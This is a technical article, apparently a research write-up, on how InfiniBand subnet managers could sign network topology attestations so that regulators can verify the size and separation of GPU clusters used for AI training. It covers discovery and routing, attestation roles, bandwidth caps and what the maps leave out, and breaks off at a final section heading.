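# InfiniBand Subnet Managers as Signers of GPU Cluster Topology Attestations

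## InfiniBand networks, subnet managers and signed attestations

InfiniBand is a networking standard common in supercomputers and in the clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train large AI models. A program called a subnet manager (SM) finds the devices on an InfiniBand network, gives each one an address and decides which path data takes between them. To do this, it has to keep a map of the devices and the cables between them. A regulator or an auditor might want to see that map without having to trust the operator, the organisation that runs the cluster, to draw it. A topology attestation would be a signed version of the map, together with evidence about the machine and the software that signed it. Vendors already sell most of the parts, but no published product or design appears to combine them for this purpose.

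### The network inside an AI cluster

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than one GPU can supply, so developers split the work across many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. In one common arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The GPUs then average their proposed corrections to the model before moving to the next step. Developers also split very large models into pieces that sit on different GPUs, which adds traffic. The GPUs exchange data at every step, so those with slow links between them spend much of their time waiting.

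Inside one server, NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over short links called NVLink. To reach another server, the data needs a network such as InfiniBand. In the terms used by NVIDIA, the main supplier of InfiniBand equipment, a host channel adapter (HCA) is the network card that connects a server to InfiniBand. A switch passes packets of data between its many ports. A link connects two ports, usually with a cable. The devices under one subnet manager make up a subnet, and a router joins one subnet to another.

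NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* recommends wiring the network as a fat tree, in which servers plug into a bottom layer of "leaf" switches and the leaf switches plug into one or two layers above. For AI clusters it recommends a rail-optimised fat tree, in which a server with several GPUs has several InfiniBand interfaces, each connected to a different leaf switch. Data can then move between GPUs over the server's fast internal links before leaving through an interface that is only one switch away from its destination. The wiring is very regular, and builders write the planned connections into a spreadsheet, generate a topology file from it and check that the real cables match. Operators therefore already compare planned wiring with actual wiring for maintenance.

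The devices on this network are adapters and switches. A GPU shows up only indirectly, through the adapter that serves it.

### What the subnet manager does

Each InfiniBand switch has a forwarding table that lists the exit port for each destination. The subnet manager writes this table, so the switch does not choose where to send traffic. An Ethernet switch, by contrast, may send traffic out of several ports at once if it does not recognise the destination. Oracle's *Understanding the Network Subnet Manager Master* lists the manager's tasks as discovering the topology, assigning a local identifier to every port, calculating and programming the forwarding tables, and watching for changes.

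A GUID is a 64-bit identifier stored in the device's own memory, and it should be unique to that device or port. A LID, or local identifier, is a 16-bit address that the subnet manager assigns and switches use to forward packets.

NVIDIA's subnet manager needs the whole map for its default routing method. According to NVIDIA, the program first works out how many hops separate each port from each LID. Then, for each switch, it picks the port with the fewest hops to every destination. If several ports tie, it takes the one that has been assigned the fewest destinations so far. A device that is missing from the map gets no route, and other machines cannot reach it with ordinary traffic. The operator's own work therefore depends on the map, which makes it attractive as evidence. However, the routes do not always follow the map, because the same program can load its forwarding tables from a file,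 and in that mode it ignores changes in the real topology.

The subnet manager works outward from its own port, querying a small piece of software, the subnet management agent, on each device it reaches. It does not inspect the hardware directly, so its information about a device is limited to what the agent reports. *Definitions of Managed Objects for the InfiniBand Subnet Management Agent (SMA)*, an internet draft (Harnedy, Shah and Swortwood, 2005), lists what an agent can report, including the type of device (channel adapter, switch or router), the number of ports, the GUID, the vendor and the hardware revision. Agents also send unprompted notices, called traps, when something happens on the network. Queries and replies travel in management packets, which have their own lane and never leave the subnet, so the manager gets no information from beyond it.

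A subnet can hold more than one manager, but only one of them, the master, may configure it at any time. Shanley (2002), in *InfiniBand Network Architecture*, describes the rest as standby or inactive. A standby manager polls the master at intervals and reads a counter that shows whether the master is still running. An inactive manager does not poll and waits for a command to change state. Every manager starts in a fourth state, discovering, in which it probes the subnet for devices and other managers (*Introduction to the SM States*, in the same book). When managers find each other, the one with the highest priority becomes master, and ties go to the one with the lower GUID. The administrator sets the priority, which ranges from 0 to 15 on NVIDIA's switches.

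If the master fails, a standby takes over. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager High Availability* explains that the new master recovers most of what it needs by rescanning the subnet, except for information that programs had registered with the old master, such as multicast group membership. The new master can recover the topology by rescanning because that information comes from the devices.

Election slightly complicates signing the map, because the machine that signs may change and the operator sets the priorities that decide which one is master. An outsider would need to recognise the standby managers' keys as well as the master's, and to know which manager was master when it produced the map.

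### Where managers run

The simplest place to run a subnet manager is an ordinary server. OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager, attaches to one InfiniBand port on the server and configures the network connected to that port. Red Hat's *Installing and configuring the OpenSM InfiniBand subnet manager* describes it as a normal Linux service that an administrator enables and starts with a single command. The same administrator can stop it, reconfigure it or install another version.

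Larger sites often use Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), an NVIDIA product that combines a subnet manager with monitoring tools, a web page and a programming interface. NVIDIA recommends running it on a dedicated server connected directly to the InfiniBand network, and supports a standby server with a copy of the data. UFM turns what it discovers into a model with an object for each port, link, cable, computer and switch. This is close to what an outsider would ask for, but a link object stands for a connection between two active ports, so a cable without active ports at both ends would not count as a link. The model also includes rack objects, which are arbitrary groups of switches or computers rather than something UFM discovers.

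NVIDIA also sells an appliance for running UFM. It describes a recent model as a two-unit rack-mounted machine with a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand adapter, with the UFM software sold separately. Some managed switches can also run a subnet manager themselves, with limits on features and network size. MLNX-OS, the operating system of NVIDIA's older managed switches, lets several switches share the job, with one as master.

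NVIDIA's documents use overlapping names for the subnet manager. NVIDIA's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes* (2026) describe MLNXSM, the company's own manager, as "based on OpenSM" and list it with the UFM package. The UFM manual gives the community's OpenSM as the manager inside UFM, while NVIDIA's security overview names the NVIDIA Subnet Manager. The command "opensm" starts the program that NVIDIA documents as its own. Most likely, OpenSM is the shared base, MLNXSM is NVIDIA's version of it, and UFM is the product built around that version. The difference hardly matters for everyday administration, but it would matter to someone checking a signed map, because "OpenSM" does not identify a particular program and NVIDIA's version has its own releases.

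### Signatures and what they prove

To create a digital signature, the signer first generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. A signing function combines the private key with the message *m* to produce a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* and nobody has altered *m* since. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe for AI hardware, the device shares its public key before it takes any measurements, and ideally a dedicated security module creates the key pair.

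A valid signature shows which key signed a statement and that the statement has not changed since, but not whether the statement is true. Suppose an operator's management server signs "this cluster has 512 adapters" when the cluster has 1,024. An auditor's signature check will still succeed, because the server's key did sign that statement. The check would fail if someone changed 512 to 500 after signing.

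### Attestation

Remote attestation adds evidence about the signer, which gives an outsider some reason to believe what it signs. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary. The table applies the RFC's roles to a signed cluster map.

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it for a cluster map |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims that others must check | The machine that runs the subnet manager |
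| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's abilities, for instance that its private key exists only inside the hardware | The maker of the server, switch or security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that good evidence should match | The maker of the firmware and of the subnet manager |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | An auditor or a technical agency |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A regulator, or the other side of an agreement |

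One organisation can hold several roles. A regulator that checks the evidence itself is both verifier and relying party, and manufacturers often act as endorsers and also supply reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes an example of a manufacturer doing both. NVIDIA vouches for several of its network cards, including ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, and for its NVLink 6 switch chip, and it supplies the measurements that their firmware should produce. A customer can build a verifier that uses these endorsements and measurements. The evidence covers the card and its firmware, but not which cables run to the card.

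A signed map could also be old. To guard against this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the attester includes it in what it signs. If the signature is valid, the verifier knows that the attester signed after the nonce was sent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the claims themselves may be much older than the signature, and they make the signer responsible for the claims' freshness. A subnet manager could, for example, sign yesterday's scan with today's nonce. The evidence therefore has to include the time of the scan, and the verifier needs a reason to believe that time.

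A verifier also needs to know what software did the signing. Computers start in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and the operating system loads everything else. With secure boot, each stage runs the next one only if that code has an approved signature. This blocks unapproved code but gives a remote verifier no record to examine. Measured boot provides that record by having each stage store a hash of the next one before running it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Measured boot doesn't block any code itself, but a machine can use both methods.

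Many servers keep that record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores the hashes in registers and can sign a report of them, called a quote. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the TPM relies on another component to supply the hashes and does not inspect the software itself, so a verifier has to trust that component too. Each stage records the hash of the next, starting with a first piece of code that only the manufacturer can vouch for.

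Boot evidence can show that a machine loaded a genuine subnet manager, provided that the chain of measurements extends to that program, but not that the manager's map of the network is correct. Birkholz and colleagues require an attester to collect its claims in a way that the component being measured cannot falsify. A bootloader meets this requirement easily because it reads the next stage's code directly before running it. A subnet manager has no comparable access to a remote switch. It queries the agent on the switch and records the reply, so a genuine manager on a properly booted machine will still sign a false map if the replies are false.

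The same document describes a closer parallel, which it calls a composite device. In a large router with many slots, each slot produces evidence about itself. A main slot, the lead attester, collects this evidence, adds evidence about the whole router's layout, and sends the bundle to the verifier. A subnet manager is well placed to do the same job for a cluster, but it has no equivalent of the slots' evidence because the agents' everyday replies are unsigned.

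### Why an outsider would want the map

Most proposals for checking AI training from outside start with the chips. Each GPU could sign a report of how much computing it had done, and a regulator could add up the reports. O'Gara and colleagues argue that this total means little unless the regulator also knows which devices were in the cluster, since a developer can report selectively.

US Executive Order 14110, before its revocation in January 2025, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose 30,000 GPUs take part in a run and each performs 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, for a total of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the regulator receives reports from only 18,000 of them, the sum is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the threshold even though every report is genuine and correctly signed. A trustworthy map of the cluster would reveal that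 reports were missing, because it would show adapters for which no GPU had reported. It would reveal this only within the network it covers, and O'Gara and colleagues expect cluster boundaries to become harder to draw as developers learn to train across several sites.

They first consider whether such a map might come from the management software that operators already run. This may be the easiest solution for what they call a friendly actor, since the software can already expose detailed information about a cluster's configuration. The NVIDIA tools they name are UFM for the network, the NCCL library for communication between GPUs, and DCGM for monitoring GPUs.

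They doubt that this would work against an operator with something to hide. They are unsure whether anyone could mandate such software and use it securely without creating easy ways to tamper with it. Their concern is specifically with enforcing a limit on cluster size, which requires more of the software than reporting does. But it also applies to reporting, because an operator who can alter the program or its inputs can alter the report. They add that AI data centres use different layouts and suppliers, and that each supplier has its own management tools. UFM can describe an InfiniBand network, but not a cluster that uses another kind of network.

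As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues consider putting the function into the chips or the network equipment and its firmware. But a server's processor has information only about its own network interfaces, and adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so none of these has the subnet manager's information about the whole cluster. They leave open the research question of whether management software, switches or the AI chips themselves should do the monitoring.

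## Choosing what the signed statement claims

Different rules about AI clusters require different claims about the network. The easiest to support is that particular devices are on it. It is harder to show that no other devices are on it, harder still to show that two groups of devices have no path between them, and hardest to show that the bandwidth between two groups stays under a cap. One scan by the subnet manager produces data for all four claims, but each claim depends on different fields, and some depend on facts that no scan collects.

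### An example cluster

An example cluster has 128 servers, each with 8 GPUs and 8 HCAs, for a total of 1,024 GPUs and 1,024 HCAs. It has 32 leaf switches and, in the layer above, 16 spine switches, all with 64 ports. Each leaf switch uses 32 ports for servers and 32 for spine switches, with two links to each spine. The cluster therefore has 1,024 host links (between servers and leaf switches) and 1,024 leaf-to-spine links. Every link runs at 400 Gb/s in each direction.

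The wiring is rail-optimised, so the eight HCAs in a server connect to eight different leaf switches. Those eight switches serve a block of 32 servers, and the cluster has four such blocks, connected only through the spine switches. The links fill all 3,072 switch ports, so the subnet manager runs on one of the 128 servers or inside a switch. Calculations that need a GPU model assume H100s.

### Which devices are on the network

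A statement claiming that certain devices are present must list the GUID of each HCA and the switch port at the other end of its link. A verifier with its own list of GUIDs checks that they all appear in the statement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Signed lists of HCAs could help keep such a registry current, but only loosely, because a GUID identifies a network card and contains no location.

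A list of HCAs is not enough to show that nothing else is on the network, because a list with one missing looks just like a complete one. Switch ports are better evidence, because an extra HCA has nowhere to connect if the statement accounts for all 3,072 ports in the example. But real clusters usually have spare ports, and an empty port can look the same as one cabled to a server that is switched off. The statement should therefore list inactive ports too, and the verifier should treat them as possibly connected.

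Reporting thresholds depend on what the signed statement claims. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second whose machines are "transitively connected", meaning linked directly or through other machines, by networking faster than 300 Gbit/s. The proposal was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a far lower threshold, equivalent to 16 H100s, which it rates at a combined 15,824 trillion operations per second.

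At that rate the example cluster can perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which is a hundredth of the Commerce threshold and 64 times the draft treaty's. A verifier can tolerate fewer gaps in the map when the threshold is lower. Missing three servers would rarely change whether a cluster reaches the Commerce threshold, but under the draft treaty those three servers, with 24 GPUs, would be a covered cluster on their own.

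O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter use of the count, which they call an adjustable cap. Each AI chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and can connect to only a limited number of them. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the limit. A subnet manager could not enforce this limit on GPUs, but a complete list of HCAs would help a regulator check whether a cluster was within it.

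### Whether two groups have a path between them

As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues consider a fixed set, in which a group of chips, called a pod, may connect at high speed only within the group and has very little bandwidth to anything outside. Ideally the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip. Such a rule needs evidence that the pods are separate. Operators may also want to offer this evidence for their own reasons. Under the Commerce proposal, for instance, two clusters that were each below the threshold could exceed it together if a fast link joined them.

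A single map cannot show physical separation. Because the scan follows links, everything on the map has a path through cables and switches to everything else. Two groups with no such path are on separate subnets, each with its own manager and a map that omits the other group. A verifier would have to obtain both maps and look for overlaps. Even then, a server with one HCA on each subnet would appear under two unrelated GUIDs, and the verifier would need another identifier to recognise it as one machine.

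Within one subnet, the operator can still use settings to keep groups apart. The subnet manager can divide ports into partitions, and a port accepts ordinary traffic only from ports that share a partition with it. Ordinary traffic also can't pass between two groups if the switches have no routes between them. The relevant fields are therefore each port's list of partitions and the switches' forwarding tables.

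This separation is much weaker, because the operator's own subnet manager can change the settings at any time, whereas moving several hundred cables takes people and hours of work. The statement should make clear which kind of separation it describes.

Small exceptions also matter. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few devices bridging two supposedly separate clusters could let them train one model together, since only the averaged model updates would have to pass between the clusters.

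### How much bandwidth joins two groups

Complete isolation would make a pod nearly useless, because even a pod that only answers users' questions has to receive and send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) analyses a cap that lets this traffic through but makes training across pods impractically slow. The idea is fairly common, and Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or latency in five of their eight proposals.

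Scher and Thiergart illustrate the cap with pods of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. When several pods train copies of the model together, each must send a correction for every parameter at every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, this is roughly 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. A pod that runs the finished model takes in perhaps 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

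Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for pods that exchange corrections a hundredth as often and compress them a hundredfold, which cuts the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, slightly more than the text needs. The cap would slow this reduced-communication training by a factor of about 100. They also consider placing successive layers of one model in different pods, which requires less communication. They calculate that, under the cap and with a hundredfold allowance for better methods, training split this way would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

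Scher and Thiergart present these figures as rough and illustrative, and the figures may already be out of date. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) report in *Pooling Europe's compute* that training across several sites has matured rapidly since 2023, so a regulator might need a lower cap. There is some room to lower it, because compression could shrink the text traffic as well.

A verifier can use the map to calculate an upper limit on the bandwidth between two groups. An InfiniBand link consists of parallel lanes, so the capacity *c* of link *e* is its width *w* (the number of lanes) multiplied by the speed *s* of each lane. A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no path between groups A and B. All traffic between the groups has to cross every cut, so the smallest one sets the limit:

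*B*(A, B) ≤ min<sub>C</sub> Σ<sub>e∈C</sub> *w*(*e*) × *s*(*e*)

where C ranges over all the cuts. If the example cluster is split into two halves of 64 servers, each half has 512 links to the spine switches. The limit is 512 × 400 Gb/s, or 204.8 Tb/s in each direction.

InfiniBand links are too fast for the caps in these proposals. Even the slowest link in the InfiniBand standard runs at 2.5 Gb/s, 2,500 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Under their scheme, the map would have to show no InfiniBand path between pods, and the permitted traffic would travel over special equipment that the map does not cover, which they expect inspectors and security cameras to check. An operator could throttle an InfiniBand link in software, but the width and speed fields would not show this.

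The example cluster would also need new wiring, because two pods share every leaf switch. A pod of 128 GPUs occupies 16 servers, and each leaf switch serves 32 servers.

The draft treaty is less strict. One of its tests for a networked cluster is whether the total bandwidth between servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, and a single link in the example has 16 times that. But chips also count as a cluster if they are in the same place or work together over any network, so staying below the bandwidth threshold would not exempt an operator.

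The Commerce proposal's figure of 300 Gb/s fits InfiniBand better, since it falls between the 200 Gb/s and 400 Gb/s link speeds. It is unclear from the wording whether the figure applies to each link or to the total across a server's links. A server with eight 200 Gb/s links has a total of 1,600 Gb/s but no single link above the threshold, so the rule would need to specify which measure applies before anyone could check compliance from a map.

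### What an InfiniBand map leaves out

The map stops at the HCAs and does not show the GPUs behind them. The example has one HCA per GPU, but the map would be the same if the operator removed half the GPUs or replaced them with a newer model. A regulator who wants to estimate the computing power behind 1,024 HCAs needs the number and type of GPUs from another source, such as signed reports from the GPUs themselves.

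It also omits the fastest links in the cluster. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) puts the bandwidth of NVLink and similar connections at about ten times that of the network that joins one group of GPUs to the next. These groups have grown from 8 GPUs to 72, with plans for 1,152. A group of that size would hold more GPUs than the whole example cluster, and none of the traffic inside it would need InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, a set of requirements for cloud providers, asks them to report which NVLink group each server belongs to separately from the switches above it. An operator could add this information to a topology statement, but it would not come from the subnet manager's scan.

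The signed statement also leaves out Ethernet. Some AI clusters, including *SAKURAONE* (2026), a system for developing language models, use Ethernet for all traffic between servers. Clusters that use InfiniBand have other networks too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a typical layout in which one network joins the GPU servers, another connects them to storage and the internet, and a third handles maintenance. A claim that two groups have no InfiniBand path between them does not rule out a connection through the other two networks.

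The map also leaves out other subnets and other buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, which includes both unreported use of known data centres and undisclosed data centres. A topology statement can help account for the machines in a known data centre, but it cannot help find an undisclosed one.

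Finally, the map does not show what work the GPUs are doing. The same links are up whether a cluster is training a model, serving users or sitting idle.

### What goes into the statement

The subnet manager could sign conclusions, such as "fewer than 2,000 HCAs", or the records behind them. Conclusions reveal less, but the verifier has to trust the program that drew them. With the records, the verifier can do the counting and bandwidth calculation itself, and can re-examine the records if a rule changes. The sample below uses records, but includes only a few of them and shortens GUIDs and hashes.

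```
Format               topology statement, version 1
Cluster              example-1
Sequence number      412
Previous statement   SHA-256 7be1...09d4
Nonce                c41f...a82e
Scan started         2026-12-01 09:00:04 UTC
Scan finished        2026-12-01 09:00:11 UTC
Manager              GUID ...0001, master, priority 14
Software             MLNXSM, [release], SHA-256 e09a...5b17
Configuration        SHA-256 31cc...f6e2

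Devices              1,024 HCAs, 48 switches
  HCA ...0001        LID 49
  Switch ...a001     LID 1, 64 ports
Switch ports         3,072 active, 0 inactive
Links                2,048
  ...0001 port 1  to ...a001 port 1    4 lanes x 100 Gb/s
  ...a001 port 33 to ...b001 port 1    4 lanes x 100 Gb/s
Forwarding tables    48
  Switch ...a001     SHA-256 88d3...1c40
Partitions           1
  Default            1,024 HCAs
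Signature            [over everything above]
```

The manager already has or can query most of this for its ordinary work. Each link record identifies the port at both ends, so an inspector can also check randomly chosen cables. The records need a fixed order, for example by GUID, so that two scans of an unchanged network produce identical lists. At about 20 bytes per link, the full map of 2,048 links takes up roughly 41 KB.

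Forwarding tables are larger. The example has 1,072 addresses, one for each HCA and switch, so the 48 tables contain over 51,000 entries. A hash of each table is enough to show whether the table has changed since the last statement, but it does not reveal the routes. A verifier checking that two groups are separate would need the tables themselves and would check them against the hashes.

The software entry includes a hash because the name alone does not identify the program. The configuration hash covers settings such as the routing method and whether the manager loads its forwarding tables from a file. It is useful only if the verifier has seen the configuration file or approved it in advance.

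The two scan times come from a clock that the operator may control, so a better way to guard against old scans is to have the manager start scanning only after the nonce arrives. If the verifier sends a nonce at 09:00:00 and receives the statement at 09:00:15, the scan took place within those 15 seconds, whatever the manager's clock showed. This works only if the verifier has evidence that the manager's software follows this rule.

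Each statement also contains the hash of the one before it. If the operator later altered statement 300, its hash would no longer match the one in statement 301, and correcting the mismatch would change every later statement. An operator with access to the signing key could still produce a complete second chain. To detect this, the verifier has to keep the latest hash it received and check that the next statement builds on it.

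### A snapshot or a continuous log

A snapshot describes the network during a few seconds. That may be enough for a rule like the Commerce proposal for quarterly reports, but not for the bandwidth cap. At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The same transfer takes about 16 seconds over a single 400 Gb/s link. A daily snapshot would almost certainly miss that transfer, and would also miss a fast connection that stayed open for hours longer than the rule allowed.

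In a continuous log, the manager would start with a full map and then sign an entry whenever a device or link appeared, disappeared or changed speed. It would also need to sign entries at fixed intervals when nothing had changed, because otherwise a quiet network would look the same as a stopped log. The verifier does not have to send a nonce for every entry and could, for example, send one each hour. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, the entries between two nonces must have been made after the verifier sent the first nonce and before it received the reply to the second.

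The log would rarely go long without a new entry. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If interruptions scale with the number of GPUs, the example cluster would have one about every two days. Not all of them would affect the map, but a verifier would need a routine way to accept replacement parts. O'Gara and colleagues expect replacements to be particularly difficult to handle with fixed sets.

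Operators have reasons to object to either format. A snapshot discloses the cluster's size, its suppliers, how much network capacity it has and how many ports are free for expansion. In a cloud data centre, the partitions might also indicate how many customers share the network and how large each one is. A log adds the dates of expansions, the failure rate of each supplier's parts and how quickly staff repair them. Competitors would value this information, as would anyone looking for the switches whose loss would do the most damage. The Commerce Department described the information it wanted to collect as "extremely sensitive" and planned to treat the answers as confidential.

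To limit disclosure, the operator could keep the records and send out only their hashes. Petrie and Aarne suggest two versions of this for logs of AI work, and both would suit topology logs equally well. The logs could stay on site unless an incident made them necessary, like an aircraft's black box, or regulators could receive them after a delay. Either would protect plans and recent changes, but a regulator would learn of a violation late. Hashing alone would not hide an individual GUID, because part of it identifies the manufacturer and the rest has only about 10<sup>12</sup> possible values, few enough for a computer to hash them all and find the match. The operator would have to add a secret random value to each GUID before hashing it.

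Cryptography may eventually allow an operator to prove a claim about its network without revealing the network map. *Certifying Hidden Paths* (Colombo, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for networks that distribute encryption keys over optical links. An auditor signs each device and each link separately, adding a shared random tag so that nobody can mix parts of different audits. The network's owner can then prove that a route between two points exists and meets a customer's conditions, without revealing the route or its length. In the paper's tests, producing and checking a proof each took less than 0.4 seconds.

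That method proves that something is in the network, so it would suit a claim that certain devices are present. Most of the rules above need proof that something is absent. Signing each link separately cannot provide that proof, because an owner could leave a link out. *Topology-Hiding Connectivity-Assurance for QKD Inter-Networking* (2026) has the auditor sign the topology as a whole. Colombo and colleagues note that proofs in that design grow with the size of the network, but they cite related schemes that can prove two parts of a signed network are isolated from each other. For a GPU cluster, such a proof would cover only the map the subnet manager signed, so it would not account for anything missing from that map.

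## Reading the topology from the subnet manager

A map exported from the subnet manager contains fields the devices reported, fields the manager worked out from the routes of its queries, and fields it wrote itself. A verifier has reason to trust some more than others.

OpenSM's public source code shows how each step works. NVIDIA's version shares that code base, so its discovery process is probably similar, with the additions that NVIDIA lists in its release notes.

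### Discovery

When a network first starts, its ports have no LIDs and its forwarding tables are empty, according to O'Reilly's *Scenario*, an extract from Shanley's book. Ordinary packets cannot reach anything yet, so the manager uses directed routes, in which the packet carries a list of exit ports, one for each hop. Each switch reads the next port number on the list and sends the packet out of that port. The reply follows the same route in reverse.

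A full scan in OpenSM is called a heavy sweep. It begins with a query that travels zero hops, to the device on which the manager runs. The query asks for NodeInfo, a record with the device's type, its GUID, its number of ports and the number of the port where the query arrived. The next query travels one hop, to the device at the other end of the manager's own cable. If that device is a switch, the manager goes through these steps:

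1. Read SwitchInfo, a record about the switch as a whole, and then PortInfo for each port, which includes the port's state and the width and speed of its link.
2. Set aside any port that is down, and the port through which the query arrived.
3. For each remaining port, copy the route to this switch, add the port to the end and send a NodeInfo query along the longer route.
4. When a reply comes back, record a link between the exit port and the port number in the reply.
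5. Look up the GUID in the reply and add the device to the map if it is new. If it is a switch that this sweep has not yet examined, start again from step 1. If it is an HCA, read its PortInfo and stop there.

Steps 2 and 3 come from OpenSM's *osm port info rcv*, the source file that handles PortInfo replies. OpenSM's *osm node info rcv* contains the code that records links and recognises devices.

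Suppose the manager in the example cluster runs on the server whose HCA has a GUID ending in 0001. Its one-hop query reaches leaf switch ...a001, which reports that it has 64 ports and that the query arrived on port 1. This gives the manager its first link. It reads the switch's ports, skips port 1 and sends 63 more queries, with routes from [1, 2] to [1, 64]. Ports 2 to 32 lead to 31 other HCAs. Ports 33 to 64 lead to the 16 spine switches, and each spine replies twice because two links join it to every leaf. Both replies contain the same GUID, so the manager adds a second link but not a second switch. The spines lead to the other 31 leaf switches, which lead to the remaining HCAs.

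Under these rules, a heavy sweep of the example takes 3,026 NodeInfo queries: one for the manager's own HCA, one for the first switch and 63 from each of the 48 switches. It also takes 4,144 PortInfo queries, one for each HCA and 65 for each switch, because a switch has 64 external ports and an internal management port numbered 0. With 48 SwitchInfo queries, the total is about 7,200. The sweep finds all but 47 of the 1,024 leaf-to-spine links twice, once from each end. It finds each link to a server only once, because HCAs do not forward queries.

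The method depends on GUIDs being unique. If a port that already has a link appears to have a different one, the cause may be a cable moved during the scan, two devices sharing a GUID, or a wide link with misconfigured lanes. OpenSM repeats the query several times, and if the conflict persists, it reports a duplicate GUID and starts another sweep. For a switch, it can repeat the query from the opposite direction, which is a stronger check, but it can't do this for an HCA.

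Replies can also be lost, because management packets have no guaranteed delivery. By default, OpenSM waits 200 milliseconds for a reply and retries three times. If a device never replies, the map shows an active switch port with nothing at the other end. A signed statement should list such ports separately, because each could lead to a single server or to a switch with many servers behind it. Since version 5.22.11, NVIDIA's manager has tried to reach unresponsive switches by other routes before dropping them from the map.

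### LIDs and routes

Once all the replies are in, the manager removes devices it did not find in this sweep. If it is the master, it then configures the network. Rosenstock (2013), OpenSM's maintainer at the time, lists the stages in *Subnet Management (SM) and Subnet Adminstration (SA) in OpenFabrics*. The manager sets up partitions, assigns LIDs and writes the forwarding tables. Finally, it moves each link to an intermediate state called armed, and then to active, when the link can carry ordinary traffic. Discovery follows every port that is not down, so a device can appear on the map even if the manager never activates its link.

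By default, each HCA port gets one LID and each switch as a whole gets one, for a total of 1,072 in the example. OpenSM tries to keep existing LIDs and stores them on disk for later runs, but it changes them if two devices have the same one, and an administrator can make it reassign all of them. Because LIDs can change, a verifier who compares two statements should match devices by GUID.

The route calculation starts with the distances between switches. OpenSM's *osm ucast mgr*, the source file for this step, first gives each switch a distance of 0 to itself and 1 to its direct neighbours. It then updates the distances in rounds. If *n* is the switch at the other end of port *p* on switch *s*, the distance from *s* through *p* to a destination switch *d* is

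*H*(*s*, *p*, *d*) = *w*(*s*, *p*) + min<sub>q</sub> *H*(*n*, *q*, *d*)

where *q* ranges over the ports of *n*, and *w* is a weight that equals 1 unless the operator changes it. The calculation ends when a round changes nothing. An HCA takes the distance of the leaf switch that serves it.

The manager then chooses the exit port with the fewest hops to each destination, breaking ties in favor of the least-used port. In the example, a leaf switch connects directly to 32 HCAs and must reach 992 others through its 32 links to the spines. These links all offer equally short paths, so the manager assigns 31 of the remote HCAs to each link.

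The manager writes the result to the switches in blocks of 64 entries. OpenSM normally sends only the blocks that differ from its stored copy of a switch's table. It clears its copy of a block before sending the new one, so if the write fails, it tries again in the next sweep.

### Where each field comes from

The table shows the origin of the main fields in a topology statement.

| Field | Origin | Basis |
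|---|---|---|
| GUID | Reported by the device | NodeInfo reply |
| Device type | Reported by the device | NodeInfo reply |
| Link width and speed | Reported by the device | PortInfo replies from both ends of the link, which should agree |
| Port state | Reported by the device, partly written by the manager | The device reports whether the port is down; the manager moves working ports to armed and active |
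| The two ports that a link joins | Near end inferred from the route, far end reported by the device | The last exit port on the query's route, and the port number in the reply |
| LID | Written by the manager | The port's reply to the write |
| Forwarding table | Written by the manager | The switch's reply to each write |
| Partition table | Written by the manager | The operator's partition settings; the manager also reads tables back from ports that have changed |

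The fields a device reports are only as reliable as its agent. The route gives somewhat better evidence. If a query leaves through port 33 and a reply comes back, something beyond port 33 must have answered, whatever GUID it gave. This assumes that the switches along the way followed the route in the packet.

The manager has first-hand information about the values it writes to a switch, but not about whether the switch is using them. OpenSM's *osm lin fwd rcv*, which handles replies about forwarding tables, copies the block in the switch's reply into the manager's records. This confirms that the switch acknowledged the write, but the manager's copy would stay the same if the switch's table changed later.

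### Reading the forwarding tables back

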